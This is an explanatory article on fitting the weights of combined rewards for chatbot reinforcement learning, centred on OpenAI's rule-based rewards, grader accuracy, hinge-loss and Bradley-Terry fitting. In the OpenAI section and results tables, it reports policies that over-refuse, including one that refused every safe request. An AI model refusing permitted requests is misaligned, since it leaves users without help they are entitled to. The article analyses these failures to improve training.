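# Fitting reward-combination weights to small sets of human judgments

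## What does it mean to fit the weights of a combined reward?

The last stage of training a chatbot is usually reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A program assigns each response a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely.

Sometimes one automatic check can supply the reward, as when the prompt is a sum with a known answer. Most requests are harder to score. A good reply to a medical question has to be correct, safe, complete and readable, and no single program measures all of that, so developers compute several automatic scores and add them up. Each score in the total is a signal. A signal can come from a rule check (a few lines of code that test, say, whether the response is valid JSON), a classifier that estimates the probability that the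 text contains hate speech, or a grader, which is a language model instructed to judge one stated property. It can also come from a reward model, a neural network trained on many human choices between responses to score overall quality. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system at Alibaba that combines most of these, with reward models for correctness and usefulness, checks that encode clinical guidelines, and rules about tables and citations.

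The combined reward is the single number that results, usually a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a signal and each w is its weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a simple version in which each prompt has its own list of criteria and a judge model answers yes or no to each. The reward is the weighted sum of the answers, normalised so that prompts with long and short lists are comparable. The paper also tests a version in which the judge model gives a single score for the whole list, so the judge model makes the trade-offs between criteria instead of a weighted sum.

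Fitting the weights means estimating them from human judgments. A procedure searches for the weights that make the combined reward rank responses the way trusted people did.

### A refusal with three signals

Suppose a user asks for something that a chatbot should refuse, and the developer wants a brief refusal without a lecture. Three signals score each response: a reward model that has learned only about helpfulness, a grader's probability that the response contains judgmental language, and a grader's probability that it contains disallowed content. (The set-up is a cut-down version of OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*; the numbers are made up.)

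| Response | Reward model | Judgmental language | Disallowed content | Total with weights 1, −1, −1 | Total with weights 1, −1, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.52 | −0.56 |
| Harmful answer | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 |

With a weight of −1 on both graders, the harmful answer has the highest total, and training would push the policy towards answers like it. Both graders scored the responses correctly. The disallowed-content grader gives the harmful answer a 95% probability of being disallowed, but at a weight of −1 the resulting penalty is smaller than the answer's gain from the reward model. Changing one weight from −1 to −3 puts the three responses in the right order.

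With the other weights fixed, any weight below about −2.63 gives the same order as −3. At −2, the ideal refusal ranks first, but the harmful answer still outranks the judgmental refusal. Human judgments about these three responses therefore only narrow the weight to a range, and the choice within that range depends on the fitting method.

### Four jobs for one number

A signal's weight in a combined reward expresses how important the signal is, but it also has to convert units, discount the signal if it is unreliable, and keep overlapping signals from counting twice.

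The units of each reward need attention first because a difference in scale can outweigh everything else. A grader's probability lies between 0 and 1, but a reward model's score has no natural scale because the model learns from comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that only the rank order of a reward model's outputs is trustworthy. Suppose the reward model in the example gave 2, 4 and 20 instead of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0. It would still rank the three responses in the same order, but under the weights that worked before, the harmful answer would total 17.10 and the ideal refusal 1.89.

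*Two is better than one* (2026) reports training on two signals, a voting score between 0 and 1 and a measure of the model's certainty whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When the experimenters added the raw signals and normalised only the total, the certainty measure dominated the training updates by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. *GDPO* (2026) proposes the usual remedy, which is to normalise each signal separately across the responses to a prompt before adding them. The weights then no longer have to correct for most of the difference in scale.

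People expect a weight to reflect how important a criterion is. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong when it doesn't. A prompt asks for the capital of France. One response correctly names Paris; another gets the city wrong but includes a heading and a friendly closing. If every criterion has the same weight, the wrong answer scores higher, because it gets two points for style while the right answer gets one for correctness.

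A developer who cares a great deal about a property may still have good reason to give its signal a small weight, because the signal may measure the property badly. If a grader flags polite refusals as judgmental almost at random, a large weight on it mostly adds noise to the reward. Rescaling the signals to comparable units can undo the effect of a small weight by amplifying this noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a noisy reward whose values for one prompt lie close together. Dividing by their small spread magnifies differences that are mostly error, and in settings with dense, noisy rewards the policy did better without the division.

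Suppose we add an overlapping signal to the example: a second grader that looks for a moralising tone and gives exactly the same scores as the grader for judgmental language. If both have a weight of −1 and disallowed content stays at −3, the judgmental refusal drops to −1.46, while the harmful answer scores −0.95. The harmful answer again scores higher than a refusal, only because one fault now counts twice. Halving the weights of the two overlapping graders restores the old totals.

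*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) considers a criterion redundant if removing it would change only how many points a property earns, and not what the list evaluates. Related criteria can still be distinct. For example, "valid JSON" and "has the required keys" go together but check different things. Some overlap may also be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) generates criteria by having a language model take several roles, and it removes only exact duplicates because similar criteria from different roles may be a sign that the criterion is important.

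One formula shows how these jobs combine. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, treat each signal as a fallible verdict on which of two responses is better. They derive an upper limit on the probability that the weighted total picks the wrong one, and the limit shrinks as this ratio grows:

(w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The vector μ lists each signal's edge, which is how strongly the signal favours the truly better response on average. The matrix Σ describes how large each signal's errors are and how strongly the errors of different signals are correlated. When the errors are uncorrelated, the ratio is largest if each weight is proportional to the signal's edge divided by the variance of its error. Doubling the typical size of a signal's errors therefore cuts its best weight to a quarter. Multiplying all of a signal's values by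 ten cuts its best weight to a tenth, which offsets the change of units. If two equally good signals make nearly identical errors, each should get about half the weight it would get alone. Shen and colleagues compare this to a physician who does not treat two raised markers of inflammation as independent evidence.

The derivation assumes that every signal has a positive edge, and it only bounds the error rather than giving its actual value. Still, it is a reason to interpret fitted weights carefully. A low weight on a safety signal may mean that safety hardly affected the judgments, but it may equally mean that the grader is noisy, that its scores tend to be large, or that another signal already provides the same information.

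### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to choose weights is by hand. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for lists that mix hard and soft criteria, giving each type a fixed weight across all prompts. Xu and colleagues also began with hand-picked weight ratios but checked them against pairs of answers that people had labelled. With equal weights on essential content, important content, extensions and penalties, the score ranked about two pairs correctly for every one it got wrong. Doubling the weights on essential content and penalties raised that ratio to about three to one. Trying a few settings and keeping one that agrees well with people is a crude form of fitting.

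Alternatively, a language model can propose the weights. The simple version is to ask it for a number for each criterion. Yang and colleagues argue that this demands too much at once. They instead ask the model which of two criteria matters more for the prompt, repeat this for every pair in both orders, and compute weights from the table of answers. The method uses only the prompt and the criteria, not human judgments of responses, so the weights reflect the language model's judgment of what matters.

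Weights can also come from statistics of the signals. The errors in Σ are hard to observe directly, but Shen and colleagues argue that the pattern of redundancy between signals is a property of the criteria themselves and that unlabelled responses are enough to estimate it. Their method removes the correlations and then weights the resulting dimensions equally. It can't recover μ, because without labels the data don't show which signals point towards better responses or how strongly. The method uses equal weights in place of that information.

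The weights of a combined reward can be fitted to human judgments. In *EcomWriteBench*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) scored product descriptions, customer-service replies and other shop texts on up to 37 abilities, then chose weights so that the totals matched the preferences of people who work in retail. To make the abilities comparable, they divided the difference between two responses on each ability by its typical spread before fitting. They then converted the fitted weights back so that they apply to the original scores from 0 to 10. It is not obvious whether fitted weights improve on equal weights enough to justify collecting the judgments.

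### Learning from a few judgments

The judgments for fitting usually come from a gold set, a small collection of responses or comparisons labeled by people whose judgment the developer trusts. A comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a preference for one response does not reveal which criteria that response met. A comparison can still rule out some weights. In the refusal example, with the other two weights fixed, "the ideal refusal is better than the harmful answer" rules out any weight on disallowed content weaker than about −1.94. "The judgmental refusal is better than the harmful answer" moves the boundary to −2.63. Each further comparison either narrows the range of possible weights or leaves it unchanged.

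Fitting a handful of weights takes far fewer labels than training a reward model because most of the learning has already happened elsewhere. A reward model has to learn from raw text what an apology looks like, what counts as an insult and which of the two people mind more, and it often has billions of parameters to adjust. The fit takes the signals as given and estimates only their relative weights. In the example, that means estimating two numbers, because multiplying all three weights by the same positive amount leaves the order unchanged, so one of them can stay at 1. Mu and colleagues used between 18 and 23 features for each type of response, a count they call "tiny" next to the number of parameters in a standard reward model. But if none of the signals detects that a refusal gives a helpline number for the wrong country, no choice of weights will make the combined reward account for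 it.

Even a small number of weights can be too many for the data. With 20 signals and 20 comparisons, unless some of the comparisons duplicate one another in their scores, some set of weights will reproduce all 20 judgments perfectly, even if the judgments were decided by coin toss. Finding those weights amounts to solving 20 equations in 20 unknowns. Such weights overfit, meaning that they reflect accidents of the particular sample and do worse on new comparisons than their perfect fit suggests.

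To check whether fitted weights also work on new judgments, researchers keep some judgments out of the fit and use them only for testing. These are called held-out data. Liang and colleagues split the prompts for each task into five parts, fitted the weights on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test. They kept all comparisons for a prompt in the same part, so the test never included a prompt used in the fit. They measured agreement, the share of human comparisons that the total score orders the same way. Agreement was 88.96% on held-out prompts, and 90.42% when they fitted the final weights on all the comparisons and tested them on those same comparisons. The gap of about one and a half points is small, but the held-out figure is slightly too high because they also used the held-out results to choose the settings of the fitting procedure.

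## How did OpenAI fit the weights in its rule-based rewards?

OpenAI fitted the weights in its rule-based rewards, the source of the refusal example above, to synthetic comparisons between generated responses. Written rules, rather than a person's choice, determined the order of the responses. The data covered about 6,700 prompts with four responses each. OpenAI's researchers also labeled 518 responses by hand, but they used those labels to improve the graders' instructions.

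In its list of datasets, OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* marks only the 518 responses as human data, so people did not label the small dataset used to fit the weights. The notes published with the code, OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), are consistent with this. The gold set is for tuning and checking the graders, and the fitting example runs on separate synthetic data. The paper is easy to misread because it describes the weights as "learned from a small dataset of prompts with known ideal response type", and its abstract mentions a small amount of human data.

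OpenAI had reasons to keep people out of this step. Lilian Weng, then its head of safety systems, told VentureBeat that a policy might change before staff had finished discussing its nuances. When a policy changes, old labels go out of date. Annotators also fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

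### From a written policy to a reward

The method starts with a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which sets the right type of response for each category. The experiments cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who talks about suicide should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges how they feel and declines to describe methods. The model should comply with everything else, including requests to classify or summarise existing harmful material.

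Mu and colleagues broke the behaviour policy down into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses language that is threatening". They did this because they had noticed that language models judge narrow statements more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. A grader gets written instructions and a few examples for each proposition. The signal is the probability the grader assigns to "yes", so a confident yes counts for more than an uncertain one.

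Researchers marked the propositions as true or false for the 518 responses in the gold set, ran a grader over them, looked at its mistakes and rewrote its instructions, often several times. With the largest model as grader, the answers matched the researchers' 93.63% of the time on average, ranging from 82.90% for whether a response fully complies to 99.60% for threatening language. The average may slightly overstate accuracy on new responses, because Mu and colleagues describe tuning the instructions on the whole gold set. They divided the set into 351 responses for training and 167 for testing, but don't report accuracy on the test part separately.

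Accuracy can also look high when a grader has learned very little. On disallowed content, the smallest grader was right 7.36% of the time and the next size up 92.52%. These add up to almost 100%, as they would if one grader nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. If so, only about 7% of the gold responses contain disallowed content, and the largest grader's 96.87% is only about 4 percentage points better than always answering no.

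Besides the propositions, five summary signals estimate which class a response belongs to: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, or disallowed. A program computes each one by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then scales the five results to add up to 1. Each response type uses only some of the propositions. Including the five summary signals, hard refusals have 20 signals, soft refusals have 23 and compliance has 18. The response types need separate weights because a property can be good in one and bad in another. For example, a soft refusal has to encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal shouldn't.

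The combined reward adds these signals to the score of a reward model:

R = R_RM + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The reward model was trained only on helpfulness judgments for harmless requests, and its weight is fixed at 1. The other weights are therefore on the reward model's scale, and a developer who replaces the reward model has to fit them again. So Mu and colleagues list the reward model that training will use as one of the inputs to the fit.

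The class signals are products of the propositions, so the signals overlap heavily. For example, judgmental language lowers the reward both through its own weight and by making the "ideal" class less probable.

The method also requires a label for the type of response each prompt calls for, and OpenAI assigned these labels automatically. Human annotators chose the same type for 85% of the prompts labeled for compliance, 90% of those labeled for hard refusal and 96% of those labeled for soft refusal. Where they disagreed, the reward might apply the wrong rules even if the weights were perfect.

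### Generating the comparisons

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues needed responses of known quality, so they had a language model with no safety training write them. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, they might ask it for one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a lecture or an abrupt change of subject, and one answer with the disallowed content. Graders, a moderation model and other language-model filters then checked that each response had the intended traits. If it didn't, the program sampled another.

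Under the rules, the perfect refusal ranks above the two faulty ones, which rank above the harmful answer. The faulty refusals are tied, so the four responses give five comparisons. The training data contained 2,537 hard-refusal prompts, which would give about 12,700 comparisons for fitting 20 weights if they all followed this pattern. In total, the dataset had 5,871 prompts for fitting and 880 for testing.

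The designers decide which mistakes the data contain, and this choice can matter a great deal. OpenAI saw this with its human-labelled baseline, a reward model trained on annotators' ratings of safety responses. In the first version of the data, only a third of the prompts that called for compliance had a refusal among their low-rated responses. The policy trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. OpenAI fixed the data by adding refusals from a list of about 50. A weight fit could fail in the same way, because nothing in the comparisons would lead it to penalise a fault that never appears in them.

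### The loss, and one step of the fit

The fit minimises a hinge loss. For each comparison the loss is

max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

and the program averages it over all comparisons. The loss is zero only when the better response leads by at least 1. Getting the order right by a smaller amount still costs something.

With weights of −1 on judgmental language and −3 on disallowed content, the totals in the refusal example were 0.09 for the ideal refusal, −0.56 for the judgmental refusal and −0.90 for the harmful answer. These totals put the three responses in the correct order, but all the gaps between them are smaller than 1.

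| Comparison | Loss | Slope for the judgmental-language weight | Slope for the disallowed-content weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal over judgmental refusal | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Ideal refusal over harmful answer | 0.01 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Judgmental refusal over harmful answer | 0.66 | −0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0 | 0.62 |

Each slope measures how the loss changes as a weight rises, and it equals the worse response's signal minus the better one's. On disallowed content, the harmful answer scores 0.95 and the ideal refusal 0.02, so the slope is 0.93. A gradient step moves each weight in the direction opposite to its average slope to reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the disallowed-content weight goes from −3 to −3.0062.

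The judgmental-language weight stays the same until the disallowed-content penalty is large enough to satisfy the last comparison. Before that point, a stronger penalty on judgmental language would widen the ideal refusal's lead over the judgmental one but shrink the judgmental refusal's lead over the harmful answer by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Weights of about −1.42 and −4.10 bring all three losses to zero.

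Any disallowed-content weight below −2.63 already gave the right order, so requiring a lead of 1 narrows the choice considerably. It also limits how far the rules can dominate, because a comparison stops affecting the weights once it has a lead of 1. OpenAI says the aim is to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary, so that the reward model can still influence things like writing style. Other loss functions would give different weights.

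Mu and colleagues fitted the weights with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, using a learning rate of 0.01. They ran it for 1,000 steps, by which time the loss had levelled off. They also used a weight decay of 0.05, which pulls every weight towards zero. This was the largest value that didn't raise the error rate on the test set. Using the test set to choose it makes the test results too favourable, though probably only slightly, because they chose only one setting this way and had 880 test prompts.

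Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, but training a model against the resulting reward takes far longer. Mu and colleagues estimated that taking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through all the training stages could take up to five days on 16 GPUs. It therefore makes sense to test the weights on held-out comparisons before training, and to add signals or try a non-linear formula if the errors are high.

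### Ranking errors before training

The test counts how often the combined reward scores a worse response above the ideal one. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, the helpfulness reward model's scores alone overlapped almost completely for perfect refusals, bad refusals and harmful answers. Adding the fitted signals separated the three groups.

Errors depended heavily on the size of the grader. The largest grader was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much compute.

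| | Smallest grader | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on propositions | 43.78% | 68.05% | 74.84% | 93.63% |
| Ranking errors, hard refusal | 5.18% | 0.85% | 0.57% | 0.28% |
| Ranking errors, soft refusal | 23.23% | 3.54% | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| Ranking errors, comply | 32.67% | 17.33% | 5.43% | 1.52% |

Surprisingly, the reward fitted with the smallest grader had an error rate of only about 5% on hard refusals, even though that grader's yes-or-no answers were worse than coin tosses on average. A likely explanation is that the fit uses probabilities and can give each weight either sign. A grader that answers yes to everything may still be more confident about some responses than others, which the fit can use. The responses were also designed to be far apart, so a rough signal was often enough to separate them.

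Mu and colleagues suspected that they had generated more data than they needed, so they measured the error rate with fewer prompts. About 300 prompts per category, each with four responses, were enough for a low error rate. They measured ranking errors and did not train models using the weights from the smaller sets. Human judgments are noisier than an order derived from rules, so we can't directly infer from this result how many human judgments a fit would need.

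The error rate also leaves out mistakes in ranking two flawed responses. With a disallowed-content weight of −2, the refusal example contains such a mistake, but its error rate by OpenAI's measure is zero. The loss penalises these mistakes, but the reported percentages don't show how well the fitted weights avoid them.

### The graders also filtered the data

There is a circularity in these error rates. The graders that supply the signals also helped to decide which synthetic responses entered the data.

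If the grader for judgmental language misses a subtle case, the mistake doesn't show up as a ranking error. Suppose the program needs an ideal refusal, and the model writes a subtly judgmental one that the grader passes. The response enters the data as ideal. At test time the same grader passes it again, the combined reward ranks it first, and the comparison counts as a success. If the program had needed a judgmental refusal, the grader would have rejected the same response and the program would have sampled a more obviously judgmental one.

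The moderation model and the other filters may have caught some of these cases, so the check isn't wholly circular. But the ranking errors look low next to the largest grader's errors on the gold set. That grader misjudged about 9% of responses for judgmental language and 17% for full compliance, while ranking errors were 0.28% for hard refusals and 1.52% for compliance. Part of that gap is legitimate, because one wrong signal among 20 needn't change the order. The filtering may account for the rest, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects. If the largest grader did the filtering, the smaller graders may also have had a harder test.

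A low ranking error therefore shows that a weighted sum can reproduce the written order on the clear responses that the filters kept. It is weaker evidence that the reward would match human judgments of the less clear responses that a policy writes during training.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that using the graders twice could produce correlated errors, but they raise this concern about a later stage, when they evaluate the trained models. To guard against it, they used different prompts from those in training and converted the graders' probabilities into yes-or-no labels, with cut-offs chosen on the gold set, so the fitted weights played no part in the evaluation. They also used outside tools and had people judge the responses without knowing which model had written them.

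### Did the trained models behave better?

The main experiment compared three large models: one trained without safety data, one trained on the repaired human safety data, and one trained with the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged responses to 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a hard refusal. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything.

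| Large model | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1, human evaluation | F1, automated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The rule-based model clearly refused fewer safe requests than the model trained on human data, but it was a little less safe. In the human evaluation, its lead over the model with no safety data was less certain, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. That difference was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from outside OpenAI, rated 85.67% of responses as safe for the model with no safety data, 95.19% for the rule-based model and 98.76% for the human-data model. Someone who considers one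 harmful answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human-data model.

The three models scored about the same on standard tests of general ability. The rule-based model's largest drop was on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, where it scored 74.4%, compared with 75.9% for the model trained without safety data.

These results compare two whole training procedures, not two ways of fitting weights. The human-data model learned from a reward model trained on human ratings, and OpenAI reports no run in which it fitted the rule weights to human comparisons. The rule-based model had also learned to imitate the ideal synthetic responses before reinforcement learning began.

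A series of runs with medium-sized models helps separate the parts, but the headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped in most rows of the results table. As printed, the model trained on human data rarely refuses safe requests and often produces unsafe content, which contradicts both the text and the results for large models. According to the text, the rule-based reward cut that model's over-refusals by 16 points, which matches the numbers only if the headings are swapped back. Two rows, for models trained on outdated safety data, fit the text as printed. Mu and colleagues kept the same headings in the NeurIPS version. The error doesn't affect the F1 scores or the figures for refusal style. The table below gives the main rows with the headings corrected.

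| Medium model | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Hard refusals in ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.9 |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |
| Human safety data, 518 responses | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% | 81.5 |
| Rule-based reward, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Rule-based reward, small hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
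| Rule-based reward, large hand-set weights | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |

For the third row, Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the size of the gold set. The resulting model was about as safe as the rule-based one but refused far more safe requests and almost never used the right refusal style. They call the comparison a ballpark estimate because different people labelled the two sets. The gold set also has a different kind of label, yes-or-no answers about separate propositions, while the human safety data consist of overall ratings from 1 to 7. The result suggests that 518 ratings are too few to teach a reward model where to refuse, but the run didn't test whether they would be enough to fit 20 weights.

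In other runs, OpenAI removed one component at a time. Imitating the ideal responses without the rule-based reward gave an F1 of 92.3 and no hard refusals in the ideal style. Using the reward without the imitation gave an F1 of 92.2, with 61.7% of hard refusals in the ideal style. The ideal style therefore seems to come mainly from the reward, and the best balance between safety and helpfulness from using both. Dropping the reward model's score on the safety prompts lowered F1 surprisingly little, to 92.7, mostly because of a few more needless refusals.

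Larger graders also led to fewer needless refusals in the trained models, while safety hardly changed. This fits the ranking test, where errors on compliance fell the most. The style of hard refusals got worse as the graders grew and recovered only with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that the smallest graders mainly reward refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well, and that mid-sized graders reduce refusals but can't teach the style.

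The mix of prompts also affected the policy's behavior. Increasing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to compliance prompts made the policy safer but more prone to refuse. Soft refusals had poor style by default, but improved when OpenAI increased the number of soft-refusal prompts from about a quarter of the number of compliance prompts to roughly the same number. A developer might therefore blame a weight for a badly styled refusal when the policy has seen too few prompts of that type.

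### Fitted weights against hand-set weights

For the last two rows of the table, Mu and colleagues assigned values to the five classes by hand instead of fitting them: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable with flaws in style, −1/3 for unacceptable, −1/3 for illogical and −1 for disallowed. They used the same values for all response types, then tried them multiplied by ten.

The fitted weights scored 94.1 on F1, against 93.1 and 92.9 for the two hand-set versions, a small lead given standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9. Those errors were calculated from checkpoints near the end of training, so they probably understate how much the scores would vary if OpenAI repeated the training from the start. Both hand-set versions were safer but refused more safe requests, so the difference is a trade-off and doesn't show that they were worse overall.

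Only 2.9% of hard refusals had the ideal style with the small hand-set weights, compared with 76.7% with the fitted ones. The scale of the weights probably explains much of this difference. With the small weights, an ideal refusal scores at most two thirds of a point higher than one with flaws in style. If the reward model scores a longer, chattier refusal higher by more than that, the total reward still favors the chattier one. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the maximum difference to 6.7 points and the share of hard refusals with the ideal style to 67.5%. The fit finds a suitable scale automatically because it includes the reward model's scores.

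The gap between fitted and hand-set weights would be smaller in a fairer comparison. The hand-set versions used only the five classes, while the fit could also use the 13 to 18 propositions. OpenAI also tried just two scales for the hand-set weights, ten times apart. In an afternoon, a developer could try a few scales in between, or a different one for each response type. The experiment shows that a badly chosen scale can ruin refusal style, but it offers much less support for the claim that 20 fitted weights beat five sensible ones at the right scale.

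### Limits, and use since 2024

The method requires the desired behaviour to be written as statements that a grader can check. Mu and colleagues expect this to be difficult for tasks such as writing a good essay. There, they would use a reward model trained on human judgments to assess quality, and rules for specific requirements such as avoiding slang. They also warn that moving the feedback from people to language models reduces human supervision and can magnify the models' biases. In her interview with VentureBeat, Weng responded to that concern by saying that vague instructions produce poor human labels too, and that instructions precise enough for people are the same rules that OpenAI gives to the model.

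In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. The published experiments use a simplified policy with a few kinds of harm, so they don't describe those products exactly. Weng also said that the method had changed a great deal since the work on GPT-4.

OpenAI has since changed its approach to refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that a choice between full compliance and outright refusal works badly when the user's intent is unclear. For example, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display may be planning a celebration or a bomb. The newer training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5 and called its earlier model o3 a "refusal-trained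 baseline".

Alec Helyar, Alex Beutel and Andrea Vallone worked on both rule-based rewards and the new approach. The rules and the synthetic comparisons started from sorting prompts into those to answer and those to refuse, and the new approach moves away from that sorting. A developer could still write propositions about whether an answer is safe and helpful and fit weights to them, but it is unclear whether OpenAI does.

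## How are weights estimated from human judgments?

When people rather than written rules supply the comparisons, a common way to fit the weights is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, describe a version that is easy to copy. They had a language model score each response on 13 properties, such as relevance and factuality, added the response's length as a 14th signal, and fitted 14 weights to people's choices. A developer with a gold set would do the following:

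1. Compute every signal for every response in the gold set.
2. Standardise each signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. For each comparison, subtract the rejected response's signals from the preferred response's.
4. Find the weights that best predict the human choices from these differences.
5. Divide each weight by its signal's standard deviation, so that it applies to the original scores.

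The last step is optional. Go and colleagues keep the weights as they are and standardise new responses instead.

Subtracting the mean has no effect on comparisons, because it cancels in step 3. Dividing by the standard deviation puts signals with very different scales into comparable units. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, reports typical gaps between a better and a worse response of 4 to 10 points for one reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for another. Graders can also use the same scale differently. In *EvoLM* (2026), averaging the scores of five small judge models destroyed the rank ordering, which the paper attributes to differences in calibration.

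The formula for step 4 comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model turns a lead in combined reward into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(w·(s_a − s_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probability is 50% with no lead, 73% with a lead of 1, and 95% with a lead of 3. Fitting finds the weights that make people's actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−lead)). If someone calls a comparison a tie, the developer can count it as half a win for each side. *OSCAR* (2026) does this when it ranks six chatbots from 1,689 human votes.

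Regression software usually adds a constant to the formula in step 4, and the developer has to switch it off unless the order of the two responses means something. If every difference is "preferred minus rejected", the correct prediction is always "yes", so a large constant gets every prediction right with all the weights at zero. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) keeps a constant in a model that predicts whether the first or the second response wins. In that model, the constant can account for a tendency to favour whichever response comes first.

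### A fit with four comparisons

Suppose one signal is a grader's probability that an answer is correct, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the other is the answer's length in words, with a standard deviation of 100. The numbers are made up. Each difference is the preferred response's value minus the other response's value.

| Comparison | Correctness | Length | Standardised differences | Pull, step 1 | Pull, step 2 |
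|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | +100 | 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| B | +0.25 | −100 | 1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| C | +0.25 | +200 | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| D | −0.25 | −100 | −1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The pull is the probability that the current weights assign to the choice the person didn't make. At each step, the program multiplies every comparison's differences by its pull, averages the results and adds them to the weights. (The step size here is 1.)

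With both weights at zero, the two answers in each comparison are equally likely to be preferred, and every pull is 0.5. The first step moves the weights to 0.375 for correctness and 0.125 for length. Length gets a positive weight because the preferred answers happen to be slightly longer on average. These weights predict A fairly well, so its pull drops to 0.29. They get D wrong, so its pull rises to 0.62. The second step moves the weights to 0.563 for correctness and 0.108 for length.

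After many more steps, the weights settle at about 1.35 and −0.43. Correctness, rather than length, now accounts for A and C. That leaves D, where the person chose a shorter answer even though the grader rated it less likely to be correct. In the original units, the weights are 5.4 per unit of probability and −0.0043 per word, so 100 extra words lower the score as much as a drop of 8 percentage points in the probability of correctness. The sign of the length weight depends largely on one person's choice in D, which is a reason not to take a fit to four comparisons seriously.

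### Least squares on ratings

If people have rated each response, say from 1 to 7, least squares can fit the weights to the ratings directly. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − c − w·sᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the rating of response i and c is a constant for how generous the raters are overall. Ratings contain more information than choices do. As Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out, two responses rated 1 and 5 turn into exactly the same comparison as two rated 2 and 3.

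Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, used least squares to recover the actual weights used in grading. Teaching assistants had marked 1,240 students' answers to four chemistry questions against a total of 27 yes-or-no criteria, but the dataset doesn't include how many points each criterion was worth. For each question, Rao and Callison-Burch subtracted any manual adjustment from the student's score and regressed the result on the criteria the student had met.

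The weights fit the scores almost perfectly on three questions, with R² (the share of the variation in scores that the weights explain) at 0.994, 0.986 and 0.985. Every weight on these questions was close to 1 or 2 points. On the question about ionization energies, for example, a full explanation of one relationship was worth 1.97 points and a partial one 0.99.

On the remaining question, about hybrid orbitals, R² was only 0.542. Rao and Callison-Burch give two causes. The assistants had graded 13 correct answers as a whole, so these answers have the full 9 points but no criteria marked as met. The assistants had also adjusted the scores of 51 of the 298 answers by one or two points. It is less clear why these adjustments should matter, since the regression subtracts them before fitting.

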